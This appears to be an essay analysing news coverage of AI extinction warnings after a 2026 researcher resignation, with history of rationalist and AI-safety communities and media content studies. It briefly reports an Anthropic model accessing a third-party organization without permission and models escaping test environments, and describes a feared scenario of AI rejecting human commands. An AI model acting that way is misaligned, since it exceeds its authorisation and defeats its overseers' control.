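The Wall Street Journal broke the story with an exclusive interview. It appeared just before 8 p.m. in New York, and Coxon began posting within twenty minutes, according to The Daily Wire, a conservative site that suspected a coordinated campaign. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

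Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied the same evening, 83 minutes after the post he was quoting, according to the time stamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a collection of such posts. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote. He put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. He soon explained that he thought the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried about a superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising advanced AI, had written that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

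On Wednesday Coxon appeared on Fox News and CNN, and Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that 10 per cent was a reasonable estimate. Paul Christiano, who had once led OpenAI's alignment work, joined its board the same day. He wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without better alignment, and that then "most people could die". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quoted this beside Hubinger's estimate. The celebrity news site TMZ covered the CNN interview in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) and told readers they didn't have to worry about AI wiping out the world "yet".

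By Thursday a senior Pentagon official had dismissed the warning as a doom loop, according to Constantin. The singer Sheryl Crow had urged her followers on Instagram to take it seriously.

On Sunday Coxon appeared on ABC's political programme *This Week*. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) described him as a former safety researcher. This was a significant mistake, because he had worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, and viewers would reasonably give extra weight to someone whose job had been to study the danger.

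Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because employees must stay for six before they can keep them. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a value that might reach $2 trillion. He said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But he still held shares in OpenAI, so Amrith Ramkumar, the Journal reporter who had interviewed him, was not quite right to say in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) that Coxon "no longer has skin in the game". Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he was sincere but much weaker evidence that he was right, since people have made bigger sacrifices over less sound forecasts.

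### What the newsrooms asked

In *‘Gambling with our lives’*, CNN's Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman asked whether the claims were new. They pointed out that Anthropic's own founders had left OpenAI over safety, and they called Coxon "a relatively junior researcher". They were right that the claims were old, but the version of their story that the local station KEYT published gave Hubinger's estimate as "under 10%", the opposite of what he had written.

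CBS News ran its main written report, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), in MoneyWatch, its section on business and personal finance. The summary quoted Coxon's remark that the development of AI "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator'". Max Tegmark had complained for years about journalists who illustrated the danger with that film, but this time Coxon made the comparison himself.

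The network also broadcast a video report, *Anthropic model gains access to third-party organization without permission, company says*, which combined news of a break-in with Hubinger's estimate. Its guest was Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology. Viewers could easily have taken the break-in as support for the estimate. It was partial support, because it showed that a company could fail to keep its model within bounds, one of the things that would have to go wrong. It did not show whether a far more capable model would pursue a goal that required killing people. The summary of CBS's first video report, *Anthropic researcher raises alarm after quitting job*, covered Coxon's accusations against the two companies but not what he wanted done.

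On Fox News, Bret Baier treated AI as a matter of national security. His programme promoted the interview with the words "ultimate super weapon". Coxon argued that countries had no choice but to cooperate, because an arms race would be disastrous. Baier also asked whether Coxon had coordinated his resignation with any third party, and Coxon said no. The question was fair, since Coxon had a newspaper exclusive and an almost unused X account. The programme's post about the interview did not mention Hubinger's estimate or the colleagues who had agreed with Coxon.

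Conservative outlets disagreed about the resignation. The talk-show host Megyn Kelly's website presented Coxon as a whistleblower in *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026). The Daily Wire called the affair "an op" by a company that wanted publicity and favourable regulation, which other critics of the industry also suspected. The outlet still thought the government should take the concerns seriously.

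The New York Times asked how people were supposed to live with the fear that AI might end humanity. The opening of its article, reproduced on the Society of Environmental Journalists' website as *AI Could Possibly End Humanity. How Are Humans Supposed to Process That?* (2026), lists ways this might happen. AI could launch a bioweapon attack, set off a nuclear bomb, or hoard the world's resources until people had no food, housing or medicine. The list doesn't explain how a company's software would come to control a weapon, which is what a doubtful reader would most want to know.

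Fortune published at least three articles of its own in two days. In the first, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported the resignation and its confirmation by Hubinger and Marks. Lichtenberg then asked why this warning had spread when similar ones had not, and Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, asked what anyone was supposed to do about it. (A note under Lichtenberg's article discloses that Fortune's journalists had used generative AI for research.)

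PBS gave one of the clearest explanations. The presenter, Geoff Bennett, established that nobody was accusing today's chatbots of wanting to kill people, and Ramkumar described the chain of events the researchers feared. After seven minutes Bennett thanked him for "all this doom and gloom with a smile", and there was laughter, whereas in the White House briefing room in 2023 people had laughed at the outset.

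Two weeks after the resignation, Linehan (2026) complained in The Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that media coverage "leaves us uncomfortably short on answers". His complaint was fair, because a reader who followed all these outlets would have learned who Coxon was, what he had given up and which of his colleagues agreed with him, but little that would help them decide whether he was right.

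### The missing remedy

Forlini blamed Coxon for some of this. She found his post vague and wanted evidence that regulators could use. He had not named a project for regulators to shut down or a leader who should resign, and he had not published emails in which managers dismissed a danger. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear".

The complaint is strongest against his claim that neither company was acting responsibly. An accusation about conduct needs examples, and he had none for Anthropic. He told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but was worried about the future because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His warning about superintelligence, however, was a forecast, and a leaked email could at most have shown that other people believed it too, which Hubinger and Marks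 had already confirmed in public.

Coxon did suggest a remedy. His thread mentioned a temporary ban, and Ramkumar told PBS that he and others wanted the United States and China to agree on a coordinated slowdown if AI became too powerful. If the underlying problem is a race, naming one project to shut down would not solve it, because a competitor would carry on with the same work. Coxon's main omission was that he did not explain who would enforce a ban, or how an inspector would tell an improvement in capability from ordinary maintenance. Dean Ball had criticised the 2025 statement on superintelligence for similar vagueness.

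### Why this warning, and why so few questions about it?

One of Lichtenberg's two explanations for the post's reach was that the public had already turned against the industry. Three separate trackers found that opposition to data centres became the majority view in February and March 2026. When Hinton left Google in 2023, there was no such anger to help spread his warning.

The other explanation was an "availability cascade", a term from the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. This can happen as easily to a true claim as to a false one, so, as Lichtenberg pointed out, the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was more credible than those who had resigned before him.

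Both explanations leave out Hubinger's reply. Axios thought it had made the warning "vastly more explosive", and Gold and colleagues wrote that Coxon's post gained attention after it. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport, a critic of the companies, wrote that the replies were more shocking than the resignation. Companies usually distance themselves from an employee who leaves with accusations, but Hubinger, who was in charge of the problem, agreed that there was no plan for solving it.

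Coxon put the attention down to timing and mentioned the recent escapes from test environments. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* expressed astonishment at the reaction to what it called "not-at-all breaking news". These causes can't be cleanly separated because they all operated in the same week. By comparison, the July letter came after the first escapes and its signatories were far more senior than Coxon, yet it produced nothing like the same response. The letter did not give television programmes one particular person to interview, and it had no blunt sentence about everyone dying.

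The argument had been available for decades, and Hinton had already given odds of 10 to 20 per cent, but editors gave more weight to three sentences by a serving employee with the right job title.

Reporters had some reason to work this way because, as Axios noted, people inside the companies have seen models that the public has not. But colleagues who agree with each other are not independent witnesses. Anthropic attracts researchers who are already worried about AI, and its alignment team presumably attracts the most worried of them. Their agreement shows that the belief is sincere and common there, as Coxon had said, but it is much weaker evidence that the belief is correct.

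The obvious next question was where the 10 per cent came from, and the coverage rarely reached it. On PBS, Ramkumar described models that learn to train themselves, then to reject human commands, and then perhaps to control drones or robots, until they decide that they can do without people. The probability of a chain like that is a product. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that someone gives superintelligence a 50 per cent chance of arriving within ten years. If it arrives, the chance that its aims conflict with human survival is 40 per cent, and if they do, the chance that it overcomes all resistance is 50 per cent. Then:

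0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10

Halving any one of these figures halves the result. A reporter could have asked forecasters about the arrival date, alignment researchers about the aims, and soldiers or virologists about the resistance, and then published their disagreements. Hubinger may have reached his figure in some other way, but a reporter could have asked him to explain it.

Axios instead explained how the number sounds to outsiders by asking readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison conveys why people were alarmed, but Boeing can base its estimates on millions of past flights, and no superintelligence has existed to provide similar data. In its other report, Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but published them because it thought members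 of Congress should know what the people building AI believed. Axios was right to publish them, but "impossible" was too strong, since reporters can examine an argument's reasoning even when they cannot test its conclusion.

By September 2026, American newsrooms were hardly reluctant to cover the danger. They were slower to examine the argument in detail, because that requires specialists and probably weeks of work, while a television interview with Coxon took an evening.

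### Senators, protesters and diplomats

Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for his colleagues on AI's "extraordinary dangers". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty. Only three of the 22 governors and members of Congress who had answered Coxon's post with calls to regulate AI were Republicans, according to a count quoted by The Daily Wire, so Lichtenberg's description of the political response as bipartisan seems generous.

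Protests over AI followed in October, shortly before the midterm elections. They gave the press another way to cover the subject, because a reporter can describe a protest accurately without deciding whether the protesters are right.

The word "superintelligence" also entered diplomacy. Axios reported in September that the United States and China had agreed to a "super intelligence" dialogue, with a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Governments take time to prepare such agreements, so Coxon probably had little to do with it. Twelve years earlier the word had been the title of a philosopher's book. Once governments use a term, political reporters have to use it too, whatever they think of the idea. This is a very simple form of indexing. The two governments could hold talks under that name and still disagree about whether superintelligence is near, or even possible.

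On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. The plan was more concrete than anything in Coxon's thread, but it came from one of the companies he had accused and depended on its rivals' agreement.

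The ridicule continued. Six days later O'Connell (2026), in *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner*, repeated Forlini's complaint in The Irish Times. She found it weird that the people issuing warnings never seemed able to point to projects or companies that could be shut down. That week's warning, which the newspaper called a "doomsday klaxon" in a picture caption, was a call from technology companies to adopt post-quantum cryptography (codes designed to withstand quantum computers). This was a specific request with a known technical remedy, but after an autumn of alarms it had become hard to distinguish from the other warnings.

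## How did the communities behind these ideas deal with journalists?

Jacob Coxon was on national television the day after he resigned, but in the 1990s people who thought about superintelligence mostly talked to one another. Many used the mailing list of the Extropians, a Californian group who hoped technology would end ageing and turn people into something more than human. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson posted there. Readers of the list already knew terms like "uploading" and "posthuman", and few outsiders read the list.

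Around 2001 Yudkowsky started another mailing list, SL4, short for "shock level four". He had ranked ideas about the future by how much they startle people, and the singularity was at the top level. He wanted members who were no longer startled by such ideas. They could get to the details quickly, but they had little practice explaining the ideas to anyone else.

The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, wanted a bigger audience. It held a Singularity Summit every year from 2006 to 2012, and according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, these attracted the general public as well as prominent thinkers. Reporters came too. In *Time*, Grossman compared the 2010 summit to a UFO convention. The summits gave magazines a scene to describe, but they also linked the institute's worry about dangerous machines to a word that most readers associated with Kurzweil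 and living forever.

Blogs brought in a different crowd after Hanson and Yudkowsky began writing Overcoming Bias in late 2006 and LessWrong followed in 2009. Most of the essays were about how to reason well, and regular readers came to call themselves rationalists. They talked about biases and probabilities more than about posthumans, and many came across the argument about AI only because they liked the other essays.

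Effective altruism then added donors and the language of charity, which treated AI risk as a "cause" to compare with malaria or pandemics. The journalist Kelsey Piper has attributed the overlap between the two movements to a shared fondness for thought experiments with large practical consequences. In November 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that its ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. By then, those companies were using "alignment" and "safety" in job titles.

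### The argument of 2010

By 2010 LessWrong had enough readers that its members worried about how outsiders saw it. That August, a mathematics graduate student writing as multifoliaterose started the argument with *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010). The student wrote that when people hear a claim they find incredible, they think less of both the speaker and the cause. An advocate whom nobody believes therefore makes listeners less willing to think about the danger than if they had never heard of it, even if every word is true.

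The student's main evidence was Yudkowsky's answer when asked what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Yudkowsky had said that one colleague would take responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety" and another would be tasked with "recognizing another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one showed up". The student concluded that giving money to the institute probably did more harm than good, and that donors should hold back until its staff took more care.

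Several of the replies to *Existential Risk and Public Relations* defended candour. One reader used to dread the awkward questions in Yudkowsky's video debates, expecting him to waffle, but found that he answered directly and sounded reasonable. This reader argued that audiences can tell when a speaker waters down a belief for them. Another had come across the word "singularity" on the "About" page of Overcoming Bias and took it seriously because the essays on reasoning were so good. The student answered that Yudkowsky attracted some people but, on average, put people off, though neither side had figures.

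Much of the disagreement was about whose support the institute needed. One commenter wanted a few excellent allies rather than a crowd who would think "oh, cool" and do nothing. A newcomer asked what a layperson's awareness was worth, since people can't make AI safer through everyday choices such as driving less. Somebody replied that legislators, funding agencies, investors and young people choosing careers might all matter. Press coverage hardly matters if the solution is a mathematical proof, which might need only a few dozen mathematicians, but a treaty requires voters to believe in the danger. The institute at first held that a proof was needed and later came to favor a treaty.

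In the sharpest reply, a commenter argued that better presentation would not be enough. The commenter pointed out that people who study epidemics have to get their ideas past peer reviewers and government funders, so "their PR is better by necessity". A reporter who can't judge an argument about superintelligence will look for signs that someone else has, such as peer review or government funding, and the institute had few of these in 2010.

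The same discussion shows how hard it is to predict what will embarrass a community. That summer Yudkowsky had deleted a post by a member called Roko, who speculated that a future superintelligence might punish people who knew about it but didn't help build it. One commenter called the affair an "extreme PR disaster". Another doubted that anyone would publish an account of it. Slate published one in 2014, and "Roko's basilisk" has been among the best-known facts about LessWrong ever since.

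The student soon conceded, in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, that the posts had themselves been a public relations failure. In 2014 the student added a note to the original post saying it had relied on an unrepresentative picture of the institute.

When National Public Radio broadcast its segment in January 2011, LessWrong readers argued about the phrase "intergalactic civilization" in the programme's only quotation from Yudkowsky. One reader cringed because it sounded like science fiction. Another thought that almost nobody would care about an academic treatment of the problem, while plenty of people would read on about an intergalactic civilisation and the machines that destroyed it. A third suggested presenting the work as protection against dangerous technology, alongside cyberattacks and lab-grown epidemics, which is close to how many advocates present it now.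 Someone added that if the institute wanted academics to take it seriously, it should not have put "Singularity" in its name.

### A duller name

In January 2013 the institute dropped "Singularity" from its name. Its announcement, MIRI (2013), gave a commercial reason. Singularity University had bought the summits the month before, and the two organisations had agreed to avoid confusion between their names. The institute did market research on a replacement, and researchers said they might feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". The new name, "Machine Intelligence Research Institute", sounds like part of a university, and the announcement listed several university laboratories as models.

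In a notice the following month, MIRI (2013) also described a move away from "movement-building". The institute handed its training in rationality to a separate organisation, and according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* it put less effort into public outreach and more into mathematics. So it had largely stopped trying to reach the public a year before Bostrom's book and Musk's tweets made its subject famous. Reporters in 2014 could go to Bostrom at Oxford or Tegmark at MIT, both well-known universities.

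Many in the community were content not to seek press coverage. One objection was that journalists choose which quotation to use. Musk once spoke for an hour about space exploration, and the headline was about his mention of demons. Some effective altruists had a more serious objection. People worried about dangerous AI had helped to start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggested that telling ambitious people how powerful AI will be leads to more AI companies. Others answered that nobody can act on a danger they have never heard of.

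### Scott Alexander and The New York Times

In early 2020 Cade Metz, a technology reporter at The New York Times, was preparing an article about the blog Slate Star Codex. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog, recalls in *Statement on New York Times Article* that the original pitch was about his early warnings of the coronavirus. He wrote under his first and middle names, but the Times had discovered his surname and meant to print it.

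Alexander, a psychiatrist, objected that his patients would find it harder to treat him as their doctor if they could read his daily thoughts. He also feared stalkers. In June he deleted the blog and replaced it with a post condemning the Times. He says 513,000 people read the post. About 8,000 people signed a petition on his behalf, according to *A grand anticlimax* by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who also signed it.

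A New York Times editor named Corbett, quoted in The Desk (2020), wrote that the paper's ordinary rule is to balance fairness and privacy against its chief goal, "to tell readers what we know". Reason's *The New York Times's Inconsistent Standards Drove Slate Star Codex To Self-Cancel* accused the paper of applying this rule unevenly.

In March 2024, Metz gave his reasons for reporting Alexander's full name to ZMD, a LessWrong blogger, in *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*. He said that Alexander was influential and therefore worth writing about, and that a newspaper leaves out facts about such a person only for a very good reason, such as the subject being in a war zone. He also said he had found the name in less than five minutes.

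Metz's point about the blog's influence is a good one, and OpenAI's reply to a lawsuit from Musk later mentioned the blog. But Alexander was worried that a patient would search for his full name and find the blog. Metz's five-minute search doesn't address that worry, because he started from the blog and looked for the name. Finding the blog from the name was much harder before a famous newspaper linked the two.

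Alexander left his clinic, opened a small practice of his own and returned to blogging in January 2021 as Scott Siskind. Metz's article, *Silicon Valley's Safe Space* (Metz, 2021), came out in February and presented the blog as a window into the minds of technology leaders. In its most disputed sentence, Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself with" Charles Murray in one post, and described Murray as the proponent of a link between race and IQ.

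The post was about poverty. Alexander had agreed with Murray that a middle-aged truck driver may be unable to retrain as a programmer, and that a basic income would help him more. The passage says that neither man would attribute all class differences to heredity, but it does not mention race. Metz told ZMD that what he wrote was true, and that race and intelligence often came up in the community, in print and out of it. Both halves of Metz's sentence were accurate, but together they would lead most readers to think, wrongly, that Alexander had endorsed Murray's views on race in that post.

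Defenders of the article could also point to a private email that Alexander wrote in 2014 and an acquaintance posted online. It touched on such ideas. Newcomer's *Weekend reading*, by a writer who had defended the Times, reports that Alexander declined to comment when asked whether he disputed the email. The email does not justify the sentence about Murray, but it fits Metz's remark that some of the discussion took place outside published writing.

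A smaller dispute better explains why the two sides found each other so exasperating. Metz wrote that Piper thought discussing both critics and supporters could be unfair, and that she wanted him to prove statistically which side was right. Piper told ZMD that they had been discussing whether the blog was a gateway to right-wing extremism, and that she had suggested Metz check its annual reader survey or traffic to right-wing sites. Metz, who said he had checked the passage with her before publication, thought his duty was to give every side its say, while Piper thought it was to find out whether the charge was true. Her method was better for this question because a survey could partly answer it.

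Alexander believes the Times was punishing him for embarrassing it. He cites warnings from people "in the know" and the article's hostility, which are thin evidence of a motive. The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed* counted about half a dozen separate questions in the affair and complained that people kept conflating them. For example, one could think the Times was entitled to print his name and still think the article was poor.

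The damage to trust was mostly limited to Metz. Aaronson first said he would keep talking to journalists, even Metz, but changed his mind about Metz in his next post (Aaronson, 2021). Three years later, some of ZMD's friends said it made sense to talk to journalists other than Metz. ZMD thought two New Yorker articles about the community had been much fairer, one of them *Slate Star Codex and Silicon Valley's War Against the Media* by Lewis-Kraus (2020). But Metz covered AI for America's most influential newspaper, and in 2023 he broke the news that Hinton had left Google. People who refused to speak to him gave up a chance to explain themselves to a very large audience.

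### Back to the public

The old argument over talking to journalists resumed in the spring of 2023, after the pause letter and the question in the White House briefing room. Some effective altruists urged advocates to accept almost any interview, arguing that attention fades within days and the public would not notice a clumsy technical detail. Opponents replied that careful speech was the community's main strength, and that a reporter's questions can push people into saying things they don't believe.

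MIRI chose to seek publicity. In 2024 it announced that it would put policy and communications ahead of technical research, because it doubted that anyone would solve alignment in time and wanted public support for a government halt to the most advanced AI development. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* followed in 2025.

Other groups paid to bypass the press. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that ControlAI, a British non-profit, had received just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with an established creator got 1.6 million. One sponsored video was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", a title that those who urged caution in 2010 would have disliked.

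ControlAI also approached politicians by cold email. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) wrote that people had advised the group to talk about current issues instead of extinction, and that "they were wrong". ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year, and 112 had backed its campaign for binding regulation. Lawmakers who agree to a briefing are probably more sympathetic than the rest, and adding a name to a campaign is a small commitment. Even so, the figures are evidence against the old assumption that officials stop listening when they hear about extinction.

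In May 2026, part of MIRI's communications team launched a small newsroom called AI StopWatch. It publishes two to five short posts a day and turns them each evening into an email and a 10-to-20-minute podcast. Mitch Howe, a former classroom teacher on the team, wanted something to recommend to his mother, his representative in Congress and journalists outside the usual circles. He complains that readers can be told that AI is about to take every job and that it is a useless scam on the same day, sometimes in the same publication.

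To track this, Howe's team collected about 3,400 articles, videos and other items in six months and had Anthropic's Claude list up to four unstated assumptions in each. After someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home in April, items that treated AI as a threat to humanity became slightly more common. Items calling such fears dangerous, or a way to inflate company valuations, soon far outnumbered them. Howe calls the method crude and warns against relying on it.

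StopWatch is open about its purpose. Its tagline is "Dispatches from a world racing to extinction", so a reporter who uses it knows what the editors believe. Critics of ordinary coverage say that people who read it often don't know its editors' views.

### The missing introduction

Some of these critics think reporters are gullible. After Coxon's resignation, Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the press of persuading people that computer programs were now as conscious as humans and about to wipe out humanity. This misdescribes the better reports, which said plainly that the fear was about future systems.

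In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies media coverage of technology, criticizes news outlets for quoting warnings of catastrophe without mentioning rationalism, effective altruism or the wealthy donors behind both. When the Future of Life Institute lobbies in Washington, for instance, she thinks reporters should mention that it received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. She wants them to ask who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work.

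Reporters could easily ask these questions, and an advocate with nothing to hide should welcome them. Her article is weaker on the warnings themselves. She calls the scenarios "riddled with holes" without saying what the holes are, and adds that their validity hardly matters any more because the movements care about keeping the story going.

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the name "TESCREAL" for the movement in 2023. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, expands the acronym on its page *TESCREAL* as transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Modern cosmism is close to Extropianism.

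Part of the argument behind the acronym is that the seven ideologies share members and ancestors, and that the race to build AGI grew out of them. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* traces the values behind that race to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. It contends that many of the same prejudices survive among the people building AGI, and that they use the language of "safety" to escape blame for the harm their systems do.

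Torres belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019. *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026), published in November, lists seven questions that every journalist covering superintelligence should be able to answer from memory, starting with the meaning of the acronym. Torres complains that major outlets give space to Bostrom, Coxon and others without explaining what future the movement wants, which Torres describes as a civilisation of digital posthumans spread across the galaxies. The companies warn that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, but Torres thinks that one aligned with the movement's values would very probably end the human species too, by replacing it.

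The history is largely right. Habryka and Torres both describe the movement's influence, though Habryka boasts of it and Torres deplores it. But Torres claims more than influence, saying that every major company in the race emerged directly from the movement and that the founders were originally pursuing utopia rather than profit. The prediction of extinction also depends on the assumptions that the builders would give the machine the most extreme version of these values and that people would not be free to stay as they are.

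Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, thinks the label is useful because it identifies beliefs that opponents share. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that human minds aren't unique and that the future will get strange quickly. An outsider might miss this, just as Americans forget how much Republicans and Democrats agree about elections. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI but don't want to become posthuman.

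### When does the origin of a belief matter?

The same issue came up when ZMD interviewed Metz again in August 2025. Metz had just written of the community's "near-religious concerns" about AI and had called the expectation of human-level machines "an argument based on faith". In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, ZMD pointed to measurements showing that the length of task AI could complete was then doubling every seven months. Metz answered that trends sometimes slow down or stop. They agreed that nobody knew for certain how to build a human-level machine. But an uncertain inference from measurements differs from faith, and calling it faith discourages readers from considering the measurements.

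An argument's origin doesn't decide whether it is true. Russell's point about systems that push unmentioned variables to extremes is as sound or unsound in a philosopher's essay as in a chemical plant manual. ZMD also brought up Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who plainly did not get his fear from rationalist fiction. Hinton came to the worry after decades of expecting the danger to be far off, which would be strange if it were only a creed handed down from the Extropians.

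The origin of a claim matters more when readers have to trust the person making it, as most do with an estimate like Hubinger's. Experts who all learned the argument from the same blog are no more independent of one another than colleagues at one company.

Readers also need to know when a familiar term has an unfamiliar meaning. "Existential risk", for example, includes any permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Someone who thinks that potential lies in colonising the galaxy could count a peaceful, comfortable world that never left Earth as an existential catastrophe. Most newspaper readers would not, so they can't make sense of a probability without knowing which meaning it is based on.

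People's backgrounds also matter when they propose remedies, because those who agree about a danger may want very different things once it has passed. The critics' backgrounds matter too. In October, Torres (2026) announced in *Humor and Dread* that talks were under way with about fifteen academics and activists to found an anti-TESCREAL institute, and asked for more money to expand it. Brennan's reply to Torres appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine with roots in effective altruism.

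## What do systematic counts of news articles show?

People who argue about how the press covers AI usually rely on the articles they remember. Researchers can check these impressions through content analysis, in which they collect many articles, label each one by fixed rules and count the labels.

Researchers who count news articles often label each article's frame, the angle from which it presents its subject. For example, one reporter may present a new chatbot as a business success and another may present it as a threat to jobs, even if both get all the facts right.

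### How researchers turn articles into numbers

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) used the traditional method. They searched a database for articles about AI published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022, and kept the 208 that discussed AI in the title or first paragraph. Three graduate students read the articles and recorded 40 things about each, such as whether it mentioned drawbacks or benefits of AI and whom it quoted.

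Researchers test the rules by having coders label some of the same articles separately and measuring how well the coders agree. One common measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The students generally scored above 0.80, which is high. A high score means that the rules are clear, but they can still measure the wrong thing.

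Larger studies use software because three students cannot read 40,000 articles. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o summarise every harm that an article mentioned and sort the summaries into categories. They had first sorted 1,060 summaries by hand so they could check the software's sorting. They dropped any category in which it missed more than 30 per cent of the cases people had found, and kept six, including existential risk.

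Their results also show how much a percentage depends on the total used to calculate it. They had 42,853 articles about AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and the software found at least one harm in 16,312 of them. Existential risk came up in 7.24 per cent of the articles with a harm, or about 1,180, which is only 2.8 per cent of the full set. Both percentages are correct, but people will quote whichever one supports their view that the press is obsessed with extinction or ignores it.

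### Thirty years of The New York Times

The longest series comes from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Ethan Fast and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired the Asilomar panel in 2009. They searched everything The New York Times published from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million articles, and extracted about 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned artificial intelligence or robots. They paid three online workers to label each paragraph for optimism or pessimism and for particular hopes and fears.

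Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. But the share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of the machines more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of that period.

The size of that increase is uncertain. The workers found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. Because the numbers were small, Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if just one of the three workers had chosen it. When they tested this rule on another category, military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong. An increase is still plausible, since the series ends just after Bostrom's book and the remarks by Musk and Hawking.

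Coverage of AI in general rose sharply in late 2009. Fast and Horvitz noted that this followed the newspaper's front-page story about Asilomar and the revival of neural networks, but did not claim to know the cause. They also looked at which of the newspaper's own subject keywords were unusually common on articles about AI. These included "longevity" and "nanotechnology" from 2000 to 2004, and "doomsday" from 2010 to 2015. A keyword needed only two articles to qualify, so this is weak evidence, but it matches the shift from Kurzweil's promises to Bostrom's warnings.

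The study had two categories for the singularity, one for hopes such as immortality and one for fears that it would replace or kill people. It plotted both trends but did not comment on either.

### Product launches and modest expectations

In 2018 the Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* reported on eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. The coverage used more sources from industry than from any other group. According to the institute's summary, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives. Such articles can be hostile, but the institute also found that the outlets often repeated companies' claims about the value of AI.

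The 208 American articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied come from the last year before ChatGPT. Benefits were more prominent in 46 per cent of them and costs in 37 per cent. This small lead depends on the sample, because nearly half the articles came from The Wall Street Journal, which was much the most favourable:

| Newspaper | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal | 100 | 58% | 27% |
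| The New York Times | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| The Washington Post | 48 | 29% | 50% |

If each newspaper were weighted equally, the averages would be nearly the same, at 42 per cent for benefits and 40 per cent for costs.

The drawbacks the articles raised were mostly mundane. More than half the articles mentioned AI's technical shortcomings, and a quarter mentioned bias or inequality. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and just five mentioned mass unemployment. Nine articles in ten were mainly about the present. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, even though the year included the first weeks of the story about Blake Lemoine and LaMDA. When they did appear, it was usually because someone was criticising them as hype.

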